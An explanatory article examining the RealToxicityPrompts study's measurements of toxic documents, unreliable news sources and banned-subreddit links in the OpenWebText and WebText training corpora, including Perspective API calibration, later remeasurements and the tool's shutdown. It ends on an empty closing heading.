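# Toxic and unreliable-source text in OpenWebText: the RealToxicityPrompts corpus analysis

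## How GPT-2's web text was gathered and how its contents can be judged

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and trained on WebText, a collection of about 8 million web pages that it never released in full. Two researchers soon built a public imitation, OpenWebText. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, examined both collections in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They mainly wanted to know how easily language models produce abusive text, and tested this with 100,000 sentence beginnings from OpenWebText. At the end of the paper, they looked for the cause in the two corpora. They rated 2.1% of OpenWebText documents and 4.3% of WebText documents toxic, and traced other documents to unreliable news sites and to Reddit communities that Reddit had closed or restricted. Interpreting these figures requires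 knowing how the two corpora were gathered and what the ratings measure.

A model like GPT-2 acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word based on all the words before it, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The model learns to predict insults and false reports in the same way as any other text, so the choice of corpus matters a good deal.

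### Reddit votes as a filter

Common Crawl, a public archive of web scrapes far larger than any training set of the time, was the obvious source of text in 2019, but its quality was poor. Radford, Wu and colleagues, who introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, cite earlier researchers who had found many Common Crawl documents mostly unintelligible, and they had the same problem in their own first experiments. Paying people to filter a whole web scrape would have been too expensive.

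OpenAI gathered GPT-2's web text through Reddit, where users post links in themed communities called subreddits and other users vote the posts up or down. The resulting score is called karma. OpenAI collected the outbound links that had received at least 3 karma and downloaded the pages they pointed to. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes this threshold as a rough sign that other users found a link interesting, whether educational or funny, and reports that it produced better data than Common Crawl.

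Three karma is a low threshold, and it measures approval by whoever happened to vote. It filters out spam and gibberish well but is much less effective against falsehood or abuse, because a subreddit's voters may like a page for being outrageous or for agreeing with them. For example, a page that defends a conspiracy theory should easily reach 3 karma in a community devoted to that theory.

OpenAI began with 45 million links. Radford and colleagues extracted the text with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, then removed duplicates and applied cleaning rules they did not specify. They also removed every Wikipedia page, since many test sets draw on Wikipedia and the overlap would have made their results harder to interpret. The version they used for GPT-2 excludes links created after December 2017 and contains slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. According to Gehman and colleagues,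 who cite OpenAI's model card for GPT-2, OpenAI also used a blocklist to exclude content from subreddits that were sexually explicit or otherwise offensive.

OpenAI withheld WebText and the full GPT-2 model at launch, citing the risk of deceptive and abusive uses. In May 2019 it published a subset of WebText to help researchers study the model's output. WebText has no accompanying list of web addresses, so nobody can directly look up which site a document came from or who shared it.

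### The public copy

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University built OpenWebText in 2019 by following the published method as far as it was described. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"* lists the steps. They extracted the links from a dump of Reddit submissions, removed duplicates and links to anything other than web pages, and downloaded the rest. They extracted the text with Newspaper, which OpenAI had also used, and discarded pages that a language classifier did not identify as English. To find near-copies, such as the same wire story on several sites, they broke each document into overlapping sequences of five units and compared the resulting sets, using a hashing method that avoids checking every pair. They removed documents with a similarity above 0.5, then those shorter than 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This left 8,013,769 documents and 38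 GB of text, or 40 GB in decimal units.

The card mentions neither the karma rule nor a subreddit blocklist, but Gehman and colleagues state that OpenWebText applied the same karma threshold of 3.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) surveyed ten large training corpora in *What's In My Big Data?* and call OpenWebText's similarity to WebText unclear, since OpenAI gave so few details. The dates are also slightly uncertain. *WebText Background*, by the makers of the later and larger OpenWebText2, gives December 2017 as the end date for both corpora, while Gehman and colleagues describe the two time spans as different but overlapping. They also searched for near-duplicates and matched about 29% of the documents. The two corpora are best treated as separate samples from the same pool, so a percentage measured on one may not hold for the other.

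The makers of OpenWebText kept the documents' URLs, so Gehman and colleagues could look up which news site published a document and which subreddit linked to it. That is why most of their findings about sources come from OpenWebText. The Hugging Face version and the copy that Elazar and colleagues analysed contain only the text, so they cannot be used for these lookups.

These corpora contain the pages that Reddit posts linked to, not the posts themselves or Reddit's comment threads. Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts*, the project page for the 2020 study, describes OpenWebText as news and blog articles that people shared on Reddit, and nearly all of the most common domains in the corpus are news sites. When the study connects a document with a hateful subreddit, the document is an article that somebody shared there, and the article's author may never have heard of the subreddit.

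### Which models learned from this text

GPT-2 trained on WebText. Facebook's RoBERTa used OpenWebText, as did Salesforce's CTRL, which combined it with Wikipedia, books from Project Gutenberg and other sources. GPT-3 trained on an expanded WebText mixed with Common Crawl, books and Wikipedia.

OpenWebText's successor, OpenWebText2, extends the method to Reddit submissions from 2005 to April 2020, keeps the minimum score of 3 and contains 17.1 million documents. It is part of The Pile, a collection of 22 datasets used to train the open models GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Pythia.

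There is little evidence that anyone still trains on the original OpenWebText. A December 2024 catalogue record by Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, *OpenWebText Corpus*, links the corpus to one of their own language-modelling papers. An online index of papers lists about 72,000 downloads and three papers for *OpenWebText*, the earliest of which was first indexed in 2025. This is consistent with researchers keeping the corpus for small experiments. These records don't show whether commercial models use it, but its size alone makes a large role there unlikely. Elazar and colleagues counted 7.8 billion tokens in OpenWebText, against roughly a trillion in RedPajama, an open corpus from 2023.

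### The toxicity score

Gehman and colleagues scored the text automatically with Perspective API because 80 GB is too much to read and label by hand. Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, takes a piece of text and returns scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and related attributes such as threats, insults and profanity. Under Perspective's definition, a toxic comment is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

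The scorer is a neural network trained on a private collection of comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Gehman and colleagues report an AUC of 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 97% of the time.

Ranking comments correctly is not yet the same as giving probabilities. A raw score of 0.7 might belong to comments that people find toxic nine times in ten, or only four times in ten. Jigsaw corrects for this with a method called isotonic regression. One takes comments that already have human labels, sorts them by raw score, and fits a curve that follows the share of toxic comments at each level and never goes down as the raw score goes up. The height of the curve replaces the raw score. If the correction works, the result is calibrated:

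P(toxic | score = s) = s

Of 1,000 comments that score 0.7, people would be expected to label about 700 as toxic. The score therefore indicates how likely a text is to be toxic, but is little guide to how bad it is. A mild but unmistakable insult can score higher than a vicious remark made in polite language.

The 2020 study counts a document as toxic if its score is 0.5 or higher, meaning it is more likely toxic than not. This count differs from an estimate of how many documents are toxic. If 1,000 documents all scored 0.1 and the scores were perfectly calibrated, about 100 would be toxic, but the study would count none. It would also overcount documents just above the threshold, since nearly half of them would be harmless. In a corpus where most scores are low, the count and the estimate could differ greatly.

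Calibration also holds only for text like the comments used in the fitting. A news article is much longer than a comment, often quotes other people, and is not part of a discussion that anyone might leave. Gehman and colleagues tested the fit on 100 OpenWebText documents, which three of them judged by hand. Their judgments agreed with Perspective's scores 88% of the time, with a correlation of 0.83. This is encouraging, but 100 documents is a small sample for something so rare. At a rate of 2.1%, a purely random hundred would contain about two toxic documents, so the agreement would mostly concern harmless ones.

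### Ratings of news sites

To judge factual reliability, the study used a list of news sites from *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources* (Baly et al., 2018). Baly and colleagues needed rated sites to train a program to predict how trustworthy a news site is. They took these sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose staff rate news outlets by hand for factual reporting and political leaning. The website covered more than 2,000 outlets at the time, and Baly and colleagues kept the 1,066 for which both ratings were available or easy to infer.

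| Factual reporting | Sites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | 542 | NBC News |
| Mixed | 268 | Russia Insider |
| Low | 256 | Patriots Voice |

Media Bias/Fact Check also has a "Very High" grade, given to the Associated Press among others, but so few sites held it that Baly and colleagues merged it into High. They put satire under Low, which is sensible for a program that has to recognise invented stories but a little odd for a humour site whose readers know it is satire. The 2020 study counts any site below High as low or mixed reliability. The Allen Institute for AI page credits the reliability ratings to AllSides, but the study itself cites Baly and colleagues throughout.

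These ratings were made by people, which matters because guesses from the program that Baly and colleagues trained would have been a poor basis for judging a corpus. The program put only about 65% of sites in the right class, compared with 51% for always guessing High.

Gehman and colleagues took the domain from each document's address and looked up its rating in the list. Every article therefore gets its site's rating. An accurate football result counts as text from an unreliable source if a Low site published it, and a botched story is not counted if it came from a High site. Baly and colleagues had themselves objected to judging individual articles by their site's rating. They accepted site-wide labels as rough training data for a program that classifies articles, but thought that testing such a program required people to label the individual articles. The 2020 figures on unreliable news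 are most safely read as describing where text came from, because nobody checked how much of it is false.

The ratings also cover only part of the web. The list of 1,066 outlets leaves out most blogs and many small news sites, and documents from unlisted sites have no rating. Nearly half of the listed sites are rated below High, but that share reflects which sites Media Bias/Fact Check chose to review, not a random sample of the web.

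### Banned and quarantined subreddits

Gehman and colleagues searched public archives of Reddit submissions for the pages' addresses and noted the subreddits where they appeared. They then compared those subreddits with a list of banned and quarantined communities. Reddit users compiled the list and kept it up to date in a post on r/reclassified, a subreddit that follows bans and quarantines. The list was unofficial, and its completeness depended on what volunteers had noticed.

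When Reddit bans a subreddit, it removes the pages from its website, and the old posts remain only in archives like the ones the study searched. A quarantined subreddit stays open behind a warning that visitors must click through. The study's examples are r/WhiteRights, which was banned, and r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump supporters that was under quarantine when the data was compiled.

Hate and harassment are the best-known grounds for a ban, but Reddit also closes communities for spam, copyright violations, or a lack of moderators. A community's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence about that community, and weaker evidence about any single page shared there. Users of r/The_Donald linked to ordinary newspapers as well as fringe sites, and a wire report posted both there and on a general news forum still counts as shared on r/The_Donald. The 3 karma that brought the page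 into the corpus may have come from the news forum.

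## What the 2020 study found in OpenWebText and WebText

Gehman and colleagues scored every document in both corpora with Perspective, but they could trace sources directly only for OpenWebText. WebText does not include web addresses, so they searched it for documents that also appear in OpenWebText and assumed that both copies had the same source.

### Matching WebText to OpenWebText

Two downloads of the same page often produce slightly different text. An editor may have corrected a sentence in between, or one program may have kept a photo caption that the other dropped. Gehman and colleagues therefore looked for near-duplicates. They broke each document into character 5-grams, which are all the runs of five consecutive characters in it ("toxicity" contains "toxic", "oxici", "xicit" and "icity"). They then measured the similarity of two documents with the Jaccard index:

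J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The top line counts the 5-grams that documents A and B share, and the bottom line counts all those that occur in either.

With 8 million documents on each side, there are 64 trillion pairs, far too many to compare one by one, so Gehman and colleagues used a method called MinHash to find likely matches. A hash function assigns every 5-gram an arbitrary number, and the program records the smallest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index. Repeating this with 128 different hash functions gives each document a signature of 128 numbers, and the program groups documents whose signatures partly match. Gehman and colleagues then computed the exact index for the pairs in each group and kept those that reached 0.9.

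That threshold is strict. Two documents with 1,000 different 5-grams each must share about 948 of them to pass. If they share 900, the index is only 0.82. OpenAI extracted its text with two programs and the makers of OpenWebText used one, so some copies of the same page probably differ by more than the threshold allows. The search found at least 2.3 million shared documents, about 29% of WebText, but the true overlap is likely larger.

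These shared documents are the only part of WebText with known sources, and they are not a random sample of it. They include only pages whose links fell within both collection periods and that were still online for both downloads. Percentages for the shared documents therefore may not hold for the other 71% of WebText. The matching can also assign a document the wrong source. If OpenWebText has a wire story from one site and WebText has the same story from another, the WebText copy gets the first site's rating.

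### Toxic documents

Perspective rated 2.1% of OpenWebText's 8 million documents toxic, or about 168,000. The rate for WebText was 4.3%, or roughly 340,000 documents. Both figures count documents, so they don't measure the share of words in either corpus that came from toxic pages.

Most of OpenWebText's toxic documents seem to score close to the threshold. For a training experiment, Gehman and colleagues set aside the top 2% of OpenWebText documents by toxicity, about 153,000. Their scores range from 0.497 to 0.991 and average 0.591. If the scores were well calibrated for web pages, people would judge only about 91,000 of these documents toxic. The group excludes documents that supplied sentences for the RealToxicityPrompts test, which favoured toxic sentences, so the real top 2% may score a little higher.

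WebText has twice OpenWebText's share of toxic documents, which is surprising because OpenAI had used a blocklist to keep offensive material out. The study describes the blocklist in one place as a list of subreddits and in another as a list of subreddits and "bad" words, but either version should have lowered the rate. Gehman and colleagues point out the contrast but do not explain it. The two groups used different extraction programs and cleaning rules, and a program that keeps the reader comments under an article could easily raise the article's toxicity score.

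Perspective also returns scores for seven other attributes. An appendix to the study gives the share of documents at 0.5 or higher for each:

| Label | What it covers | OpenWebText | WebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude or disrespectful text | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Severe toxicity | Very hateful or aggressive text | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Profanity | Swearing and obscene language | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Insult | Inflammatory or negative remarks about people | 3.3% | 5.0% |
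| Sexual | Sexual acts, body parts, lewd content | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Flirtation | Pickup lines, compliments, innuendo | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Identity attack | Hateful remarks about someone's identity | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Threat | Stated intention to harm someone | 5.5% | 4.2% |

WebText has higher rates for five of the labels, while OpenWebText has more flirtation, identity attacks and threats. Gehman and colleagues call that last difference interesting but do not discuss it further.

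WebText's eight rates are oddly close together, all between 4.1% and 5.0%, while OpenWebText's range from 1.4% to 7.9%. Severe toxicity should be considerably rarer than toxicity, and in OpenWebText it is about a third rarer, but in WebText the two rates are almost equal. This pattern would appear if about 4% of WebText documents scored high on every label, either because they are that toxic or because something about the text caused scoring errors. The study does not mention the pattern, and the published percentages are not enough to determine its cause. Until this is explained, the claim that WebText is twice as toxic as OpenWebText deserves some caution. Gehman and colleagues released their scores for all of OpenWebText, so others can recheck that half of the comparison, but WebText is not public.

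In OpenWebText, more than twice as many documents fall under the threat and identity-attack labels as under toxicity. This is surprising, because a threat or an attack on someone's identity is disrespectful and so should also count as toxic. A likely reason is that OpenWebText consists largely of news, and reports about terrorism, crime or racism use the language of threats and hatred without making threats.

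The study also includes the Toronto Books Corpus, a collection of about 7,000 books that OpenAI used to train GPT-1. Perspective rated 9.1% of 100,000 randomly chosen sentences from these books as toxic. This rate is higher than the one for web pages linked from Reddit, but the two aren't directly comparable because the books were scored by sentence and the web pages by document. An angry line of dialogue counts as a toxic sentence, even though the whole novel containing it might score quite low. The study's two examples from the books are a shouted insult and a description of a menacing man, both from fiction.

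### Are these rates normal for the web?

Gehman and colleagues write that their rates agree with earlier findings that 0.1% to 3% of online content is abusive, and suggest that the two corpora merely reflect the "natural" rate of toxicity. The evidence for this is weak, so Reddit's voters may still have picked out especially toxic pages.

The range comes from *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* by Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), who collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 and paid online workers to label 80,000 of them. They mention the range in passing, to explain why a random sample would contain too few abusive tweets to train a classifier. They cite no source for it and say the rate depends on the label. Their labelled tweets don't directly show the natural rate either, because the researchers deliberately added tweets that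 combined an offensive word with strongly negative sentiment.

Even if the range is right for Twitter, it concerns short posts that people would call abusive, while the 2020 study used software to score web pages, which are much longer. WebText's 4.3% is also outside the range. Only three of the sixteen percentages in the table above are at or below 3%: OpenWebText's rates for toxicity, severe toxicity and profanity. To show that the corpora are typical of the web, the study would need a random sample of web pages scored in the same way, which it doesn't have.

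### Unreliable news sites

Gehman and colleagues compared the factual reliability of each rated news site in OpenWebText with the share of its documents that were toxic. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was -0.35. It would be -1 if a higher reliability rating always went with a lower share of toxic documents, and 0 if the rankings had no overall tendency to rise or fall together. A value of -0.35 indicates a moderate tendency with plenty of exceptions. Sites with low ratings supplied fewer documents than reliable ones, but a larger share of their documents was toxic.

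The correlation does not establish a cause. Publishers who care little about accuracy may also tolerate insults, but subject matter could account for some of the correlation. A site about political quarrels will contain more insults than one about local business, regardless of how carefully either is fact-checked. Satire sites, which are rated Low, may add to the correlation if their jokes are crude.

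A document can be unreliable or toxic without being both. An article recommending a useless cancer cure in a warm, considerate tone would get a very low toxicity score. A careful newspaper report on a harassment trial may score above 0.5 if it quotes the abusive messages at length. A filter that removes toxic documents would keep the cancer article and might well discard the trial report.

Gehman and colleagues found at least 272,000 documents from low or mixed reliability sites in the part of WebText that they could match. They give this as at least 12% of the shared documents "with news reliability ratings", but the percentage appears to be of all shared documents. If 272,000 is 12%, the total is about 2.27 million, nearly the whole overlap of 2.3 million. The wording would be correct only if nearly every shared document came from one of the 1,066 rated outlets, which is hard to believe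 of a corpus that also contains blogs and many small websites.

The 12% is more likely the share of all shared documents, including those without a rating. The share among rated documents would then be higher. If half of the shared documents had a rating, for example, the 272,000 would make up about 24% of the rated ones. The study does not report how many had a rating, so the count of 272,000 is safer to use than the percentage. That count means at least about 3.4% of all WebText documents came from such sites.

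The project page credits AllSides for the reliability ratings, which must be a mistake. According to AllSides' *News Curation Principles*, the company rates the perspective of news outlets, not their credibility or accuracy. The study took its ratings from Baly and colleagues, and they date from 2018. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* describes a new scoring system for all reviews from January 2025 onward, so looking up the same sites today could give somewhat different counts.

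### Banned and quarantined subreddits

At least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText came from links shared on banned or quarantined subreddits. Gehman and colleagues give this as "at least 3%" of the corpus, which is slightly high, since 212,000 out of 8 million documents is 2.65%. The percentage would be closer to 3% if they divided by a smaller total, such as the number of documents whose addresses they found in the Reddit archives, but they do not report a smaller total.

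RealToxicityPrompts found at least 63,000 such documents in the overlap with WebText. They make up 2.7% of the 2.3 million shared documents, nearly the same rate as in OpenWebText as a whole. OpenAI's blocklist of subreddits therefore seems to have done little to keep these pages out. The list may not have included the subreddits that shared them. Even if it did, a page could still enter WebText through a link on another subreddit.

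GPT-2's training data contained at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald and 4,000 shared on r/WhiteRights, the two communities the study names. The Trump forum accounts for nearly two thirds of the 63,000 documents. It was one of Reddit's largest political communities and its users posted many news links, so size alone could explain much of that share.

The published version of the study, from November 2020, describes r/The_Donald as quarantined, but Reddit had banned the forum on June 29 of that year, according to Axios' *Reddit bans The_Donald forum as part of major hate speech purge* (2020). The error does not affect the study's totals, which combine banned and quarantined communities. However, the same purge removed about 2,000 subreddits, and a list made before the purge would have missed any that Reddit had not already restricted. The effect is probably small, since Axios reports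 that the vast majority were inactive and only about 200 had more than 10 daily users.

WebText contains no links from after December 2017, when r/The_Donald was still an ordinary open forum. OpenAI therefore could not have relied on Reddit's decisions to exclude the subreddit and would have had to make that judgment itself.

Reddit's reasons for banning r/The_Donald concerned how users behaved on the site and had little to do with the pages they linked to. According to Vanian (2020), in *Reddit bans r/The_Donald as it updates its policies about hate speech*, the company objected that the community hosted and upvoted more rule-breaking content than average. Reddit's chief executive also complained that its users antagonized other communities.

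Documents shared on these subreddits were nevertheless toxic more often than others. This comparison counts a document as toxic if any of the eight labels reaches 0.5, which is a looser definition than the one used for the study's headline figure. At least 7.9% of OpenWebText is toxic by the looser definition, since that share passes the threshold for flirtation alone. The usual definition gives 2.1%. The comparison supports the claim that these communities shared more objectionable pages, but it does not show how much toxicity rates differ under the usual definition.

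Two excerpts in the study show how hard it is to judge a document's character from its toxicity score. The first, from a page posted to r/The_Donald, scores 0.84. It accuses the left of tolerating misogyny against conservative women, and much of its foul language consists of insults against Melania Trump that it cites as proof. The second, from a page posted to r/WhiteRights, scores only 0.61. It attacks the "anti White media" and calls for publicly shaming journalists. Many readers would find the second excerpt more hateful, even though its language is less coarse.

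Gehman and colleagues also looked at the sources of the 1,225 sentence beginnings that led all five unmodified language models to produce at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. At least 10% of these came from unreliable news sites or from pages shared on banned or quarantined subreddits. Unreliable news sites alone account for 12% of the documents that OpenWebText shares with WebText, so unless the rate is much lower in the rest of OpenWebText, these sentence beginnings came from such sources about as often as one would expect by chance.

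### Why the source counts are minimums

The counts of documents from unreliable sites and restricted subreddits are probably too low because the lists of rated sites and restricted subreddits are incomplete and Reddit archives have gaps. Links posted in shortened or mobile form also may not match the addresses in the corpus. For WebText, the counts also leave out the documents with no close match in OpenWebText, about 71% of WebText.

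The matching also made a few errors of the opposite kind, such as assigning wire stories to the wrong site. These should be much less common than the omissions, because they occur only when the same text entered the two corpora from different places.

In its discussion of limits, the study describes its toxicity estimates as a "lower bound" because of missing metadata and incomplete source lists. That reason applies only to the source counts. Perspective scored the text of every document without using its address or Reddit history, so these gaps could not have lowered the toxicity rates of 2.1% and 4.3%. Those rates could be too high or too low, depending on how Perspective handles long web pages.

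## How far the figures hold up under later measurement

The toxicity rates of 2.1% for OpenWebText and 4.3% for WebText are based entirely on Perspective scores, so any systematic error in those scores also affects the rates. Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgments and tested whether Perspective gives higher scores to African American English. Other researchers have since measured OpenWebText with different tools and scored some of its sentences with a later version of Perspective.

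### Checks in the original study

Three authors judged 100 OpenWebText documents by hand and agreed with Perspective 88% of the time, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 passages generated by GPT-2, agreement was 80% and the correlation was 0.65.

The paper does not explain how the documents were chosen, which makes the 88% agreement hard to interpret. If they were chosen at random, Perspective flagged only about two, so at least ten of the twelve disagreements were documents that people found toxic and Perspective did not. That would put the true rate at 10% or more. More likely, the sample contained extra toxic documents, which would also fit the high correlation better. But agreement on a sample like that mainly shows that Perspective can separate fairly clear cases, and is weak evidence about how it handles ordinary documents, which make up nearly the whole corpus.

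Even rare mistakes about ordinary documents matter. Let p be the true share of toxic documents, c the share of these that Perspective catches, and f the share of harmless documents that it flags by mistake. Then:

measured rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f

The measured toxicity rate of 2.1%, unlike the source counts, could be well off in either direction, as two invented sets of error rates show. If Perspective catches 80% of toxic documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the true rate is 1.4%. If it catches only half of the toxic documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, the true rate is 4.0%.

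There is evidence of both kinds of error. For the dialect test, Gehman and colleagues used a program that estimates from a text's words how likely it is to be in African American English. Toxicity scores rose with this likelihood, with a correlation of 0.16 for the first halves of sentences in RealToxicityPrompts and 0.21 for the second halves. Both correlations are weak, and the first corresponds to less than 3% of the variation in scores. They can't prove bias on their own, since the sentences identified as African American English might contain more insults, but earlier studies found the same pattern in toxicity classifiers. OpenWebText is mostly news, so dialect probably has little effect on the overall 2.1% figure, though it matters more when the score decides which texts to remove.

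Perspective's toxicity scores also depend heavily on individual words. Among the sentence beginnings, toxicity had a correlation of 0.43 with swearing, 0.10 with the words "woman", "gay" and "black", and 0.04 with "man", "straight" and "white".

Abuse without such words is easier to miss. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which Perspective missed hate speech that relies on background knowledge and detected antisemitism only at a very basic level. It also cites studies in which Perspective wrongly flagged replies that argue against hate.

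### What a score of 0.5 means

Hartmann and colleagues dispute that Perspective's score can be read as a probability, as Gehman and colleagues read it. Citing Jigsaw's technical documentation, they report that it normalises scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half harmless. A score of 0.5 would then mean even odds only where half of all texts are toxic. In a corpus where the true share is p, a text with score s would have this chance of being toxic:

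P(toxic | score = s) = s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p))

If 2% of documents are toxic, a document that scores 0.5 has a 2% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has about a 16% chance. Most of the documents that the study counted as toxic would then be non-toxic.

This is probably too pessimistic. The formula assumes that Perspective separates toxic from harmless text exactly as well on web pages as on the comments in that dataset. If the sample the three authors checked contained many flagged documents, and so few of those were toxic, they should also have disagreed with Perspective much more often. Still, a high score is weaker evidence of toxicity than it looks. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only 50% of participants agreed with Perspective about content it had rated 90% likely to be toxic. Other things being equal, the odds of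 rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for participants who identified as LGBTQ+ as for those who did not, so the "true" rate depends partly on who is judging.

A more basic problem may be that the 2.1% describes only the openings of long documents. Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2023 paper, write that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, about a sixth of the median OpenWebText document's 3,185. Gehman and colleagues do not explain how they submitted whole documents. They may have split them into pieces and combined the scores, or the limit may not have applied in 2020. In either case, the scores would cover the full text.

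### A second measurement of OpenWebText

Elazar and colleagues measured toxicity in OpenWebText without Perspective, using a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter. It flagged 16.47% of documents, nearly eight times the RealToxicityPrompts figure and the highest share among their ten corpora. In a separate test, 13.8% of documents contained a term from a list of possibly offensive words. The classifier flagged only 5.75% of C4, a web corpus whose makers had removed pages containing certain keywords.

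The 16.47% does not contradict the 2.1%, because the two studies count different things. Elazar and colleagues ran the classifier on each sentence separately and counted a document as toxic if it contained even one flagged sentence. A long news report with one rude quotation would therefore count, although its overall score might be low. If a document has n sentences and each has an independent chance q of being flagged, then:

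share of documents flagged = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 30 sentences has an independent 0.6% chance of being flagged, the chance that at least one is flagged is 16.5%. The classifier could produce this figure for a corpus with no toxic text if it wrongly flagged one sentence in 167.

Document length also helps explain the gap between OpenWebText and C4. The median document has 634 tokens in OpenWebText and 227 in C4. If 634 tokens make 30 sentences, 227 make about 11, and the same 0.6% chance per sentence would flag 6.4% of documents that long, close to the 5.75% measured for C4. The calculation is rough, since toxic sentences tend to occur together and document lengths vary, but it shows that OpenWebText could rank first without having a higher share of toxic sentences.

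A count of offensive terms per million tokens removes most of the effect of length. The last column below adds up the two categories of possibly offensive terms that Elazar and colleagues report:

| Corpus | Flagged by classifier | Matched by word list | Median tokens per document | Offensive terms per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 16.47% | 13.8% | 634 | 477 |
| RedPajama | 10.3% | 7.88% | 514 | 291 |
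| OSCAR | 9.58% | 8.97% | 423 | 514 |
| The Pile | 8.27% | 7.67% | 361 | 312 |
| C4 | 5.75% | 0.01% | 227 | 1 |

By this measure, OpenWebText is slightly below OSCAR, another web corpus, but well above RedPajama and The Pile. Document length can distort the word-list results too. The list matched 17.0% of documents in peS2o, more than in any other corpus, although peS2o consists of scientific papers. Its median document has 4,582 tokens, which gives a listed word many chances to appear.

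Gehman and colleagues released Perspective scores for OpenWebText documents and for passages within them. For a more direct comparison, anyone could use these scores to calculate the percentage of documents that contain at least one toxic passage, and set it against the 2.1% on the same scale.

### Scores that changed after 2020

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it, so the same text could get a different score a few years later. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of toxic sentence beginnings fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%. About 10,000 sentence beginnings went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

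The scores for full sentences changed just as much. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scoring range, so half scored 0.5 or higher. By 2023 only a quarter did, and the number scoring at least 0.75 fell from 25,000 to 5,228. The text had not changed, so the whole difference comes from changes to Perspective.

The 2.1% cannot be halved as well, because of how the test sentences were selected. Some sentences reached the top range in 2020 because that version overrated them. A different version would make different mistakes and give many of these sentences lower scores, even if it were just as strict on average. The test also took equal numbers of sentences from each range, so it contained far more high-scoring sentences than a random sample of the corpus would.

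A later version of Perspective API might well have flagged fewer documents. The most toxic 2% of OpenWebText averaged only 0.591 in 2020, and the average score of the sentence beginnings fell by 0.10 between the two versions. A drop that size would put a typical flagged document just below the threshold. However, scores for whole documents may have changed less than scores for short passages. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored sentences and model outputs but no whole documents, so their results do not give a new rate for the corpus.

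Their results also affect the other labels in the 2020 study. Scores for threats and severe toxicity changed the most, so the 2020 rates for these two labels, which already looked odd, are especially hard to compare with later ones.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the document scoring or apply the same scale to a newer corpus unless Jigsaw releases the models. Even now, a new run would use the current version of Perspective instead of the one from 2020.

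Many other studies face the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to filter training data. Most of the rest compared it with other classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern such tools themselves, but acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it.

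To preserve some of the evidence, they released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. This archive is too small to include new scores for all of OpenWebText, which has about 8 million documents. The scores that Gehman and colleagues released therefore remain important, although they come from a single version of Perspective.

### Unreliable news and toxic comments

Gehman and colleagues also found that less reliable news sites had a larger share of toxic documents. In *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices*, Hanley and Durumeric (2025) studied the related question of whether links to unreliable sites attract more toxic comments on Reddit. They collected 1.6 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021 and identified posts linking to 1,054 unreliable and 3,754 reliable news sites, which they classified mainly using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. They counted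 a comment as toxic if Perspective's severe toxicity score exceeded 0.80, a much stricter rule than the 2020 study's.

Hanley and Durumeric found that 1.55% of comments under links to unreliable sites were toxic, compared with 1.24% under links to reliable ones. Part of this gap could exist because unreliable links appear more often in hostile communities, so they also compared the two kinds of links within the same subreddits. In that comparison, the toxicity rate was on average 32% higher, or 0.35 percentage points, under unreliable links.

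A second analysis weakens the case that the links cause the toxicity. Hanley and Durumeric fitted a regression that drops factors that add little to the prediction. It dropped the reliability of the linked site but kept the usual toxicity of the commenters and of the subreddit, which seem to be better predictors. Research on other platforms is also mixed. Hanley and Durumeric cite one study that found more toxicity around false headlines on X, and another that found toxic language equally common in X conversations about reliable and unreliable news.

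The Reddit study only indirectly supports the finding about OpenWebText, because it scores readers' comments, while the 2020 study scored the pages themselves. Readers may argue furiously over a politely written article that makes a false claim, or leave no comments on one full of insults. The two studies also share their main tools, Perspective and Media Bias/Fact Check, so errors in either tool could affect both.

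### The source counts

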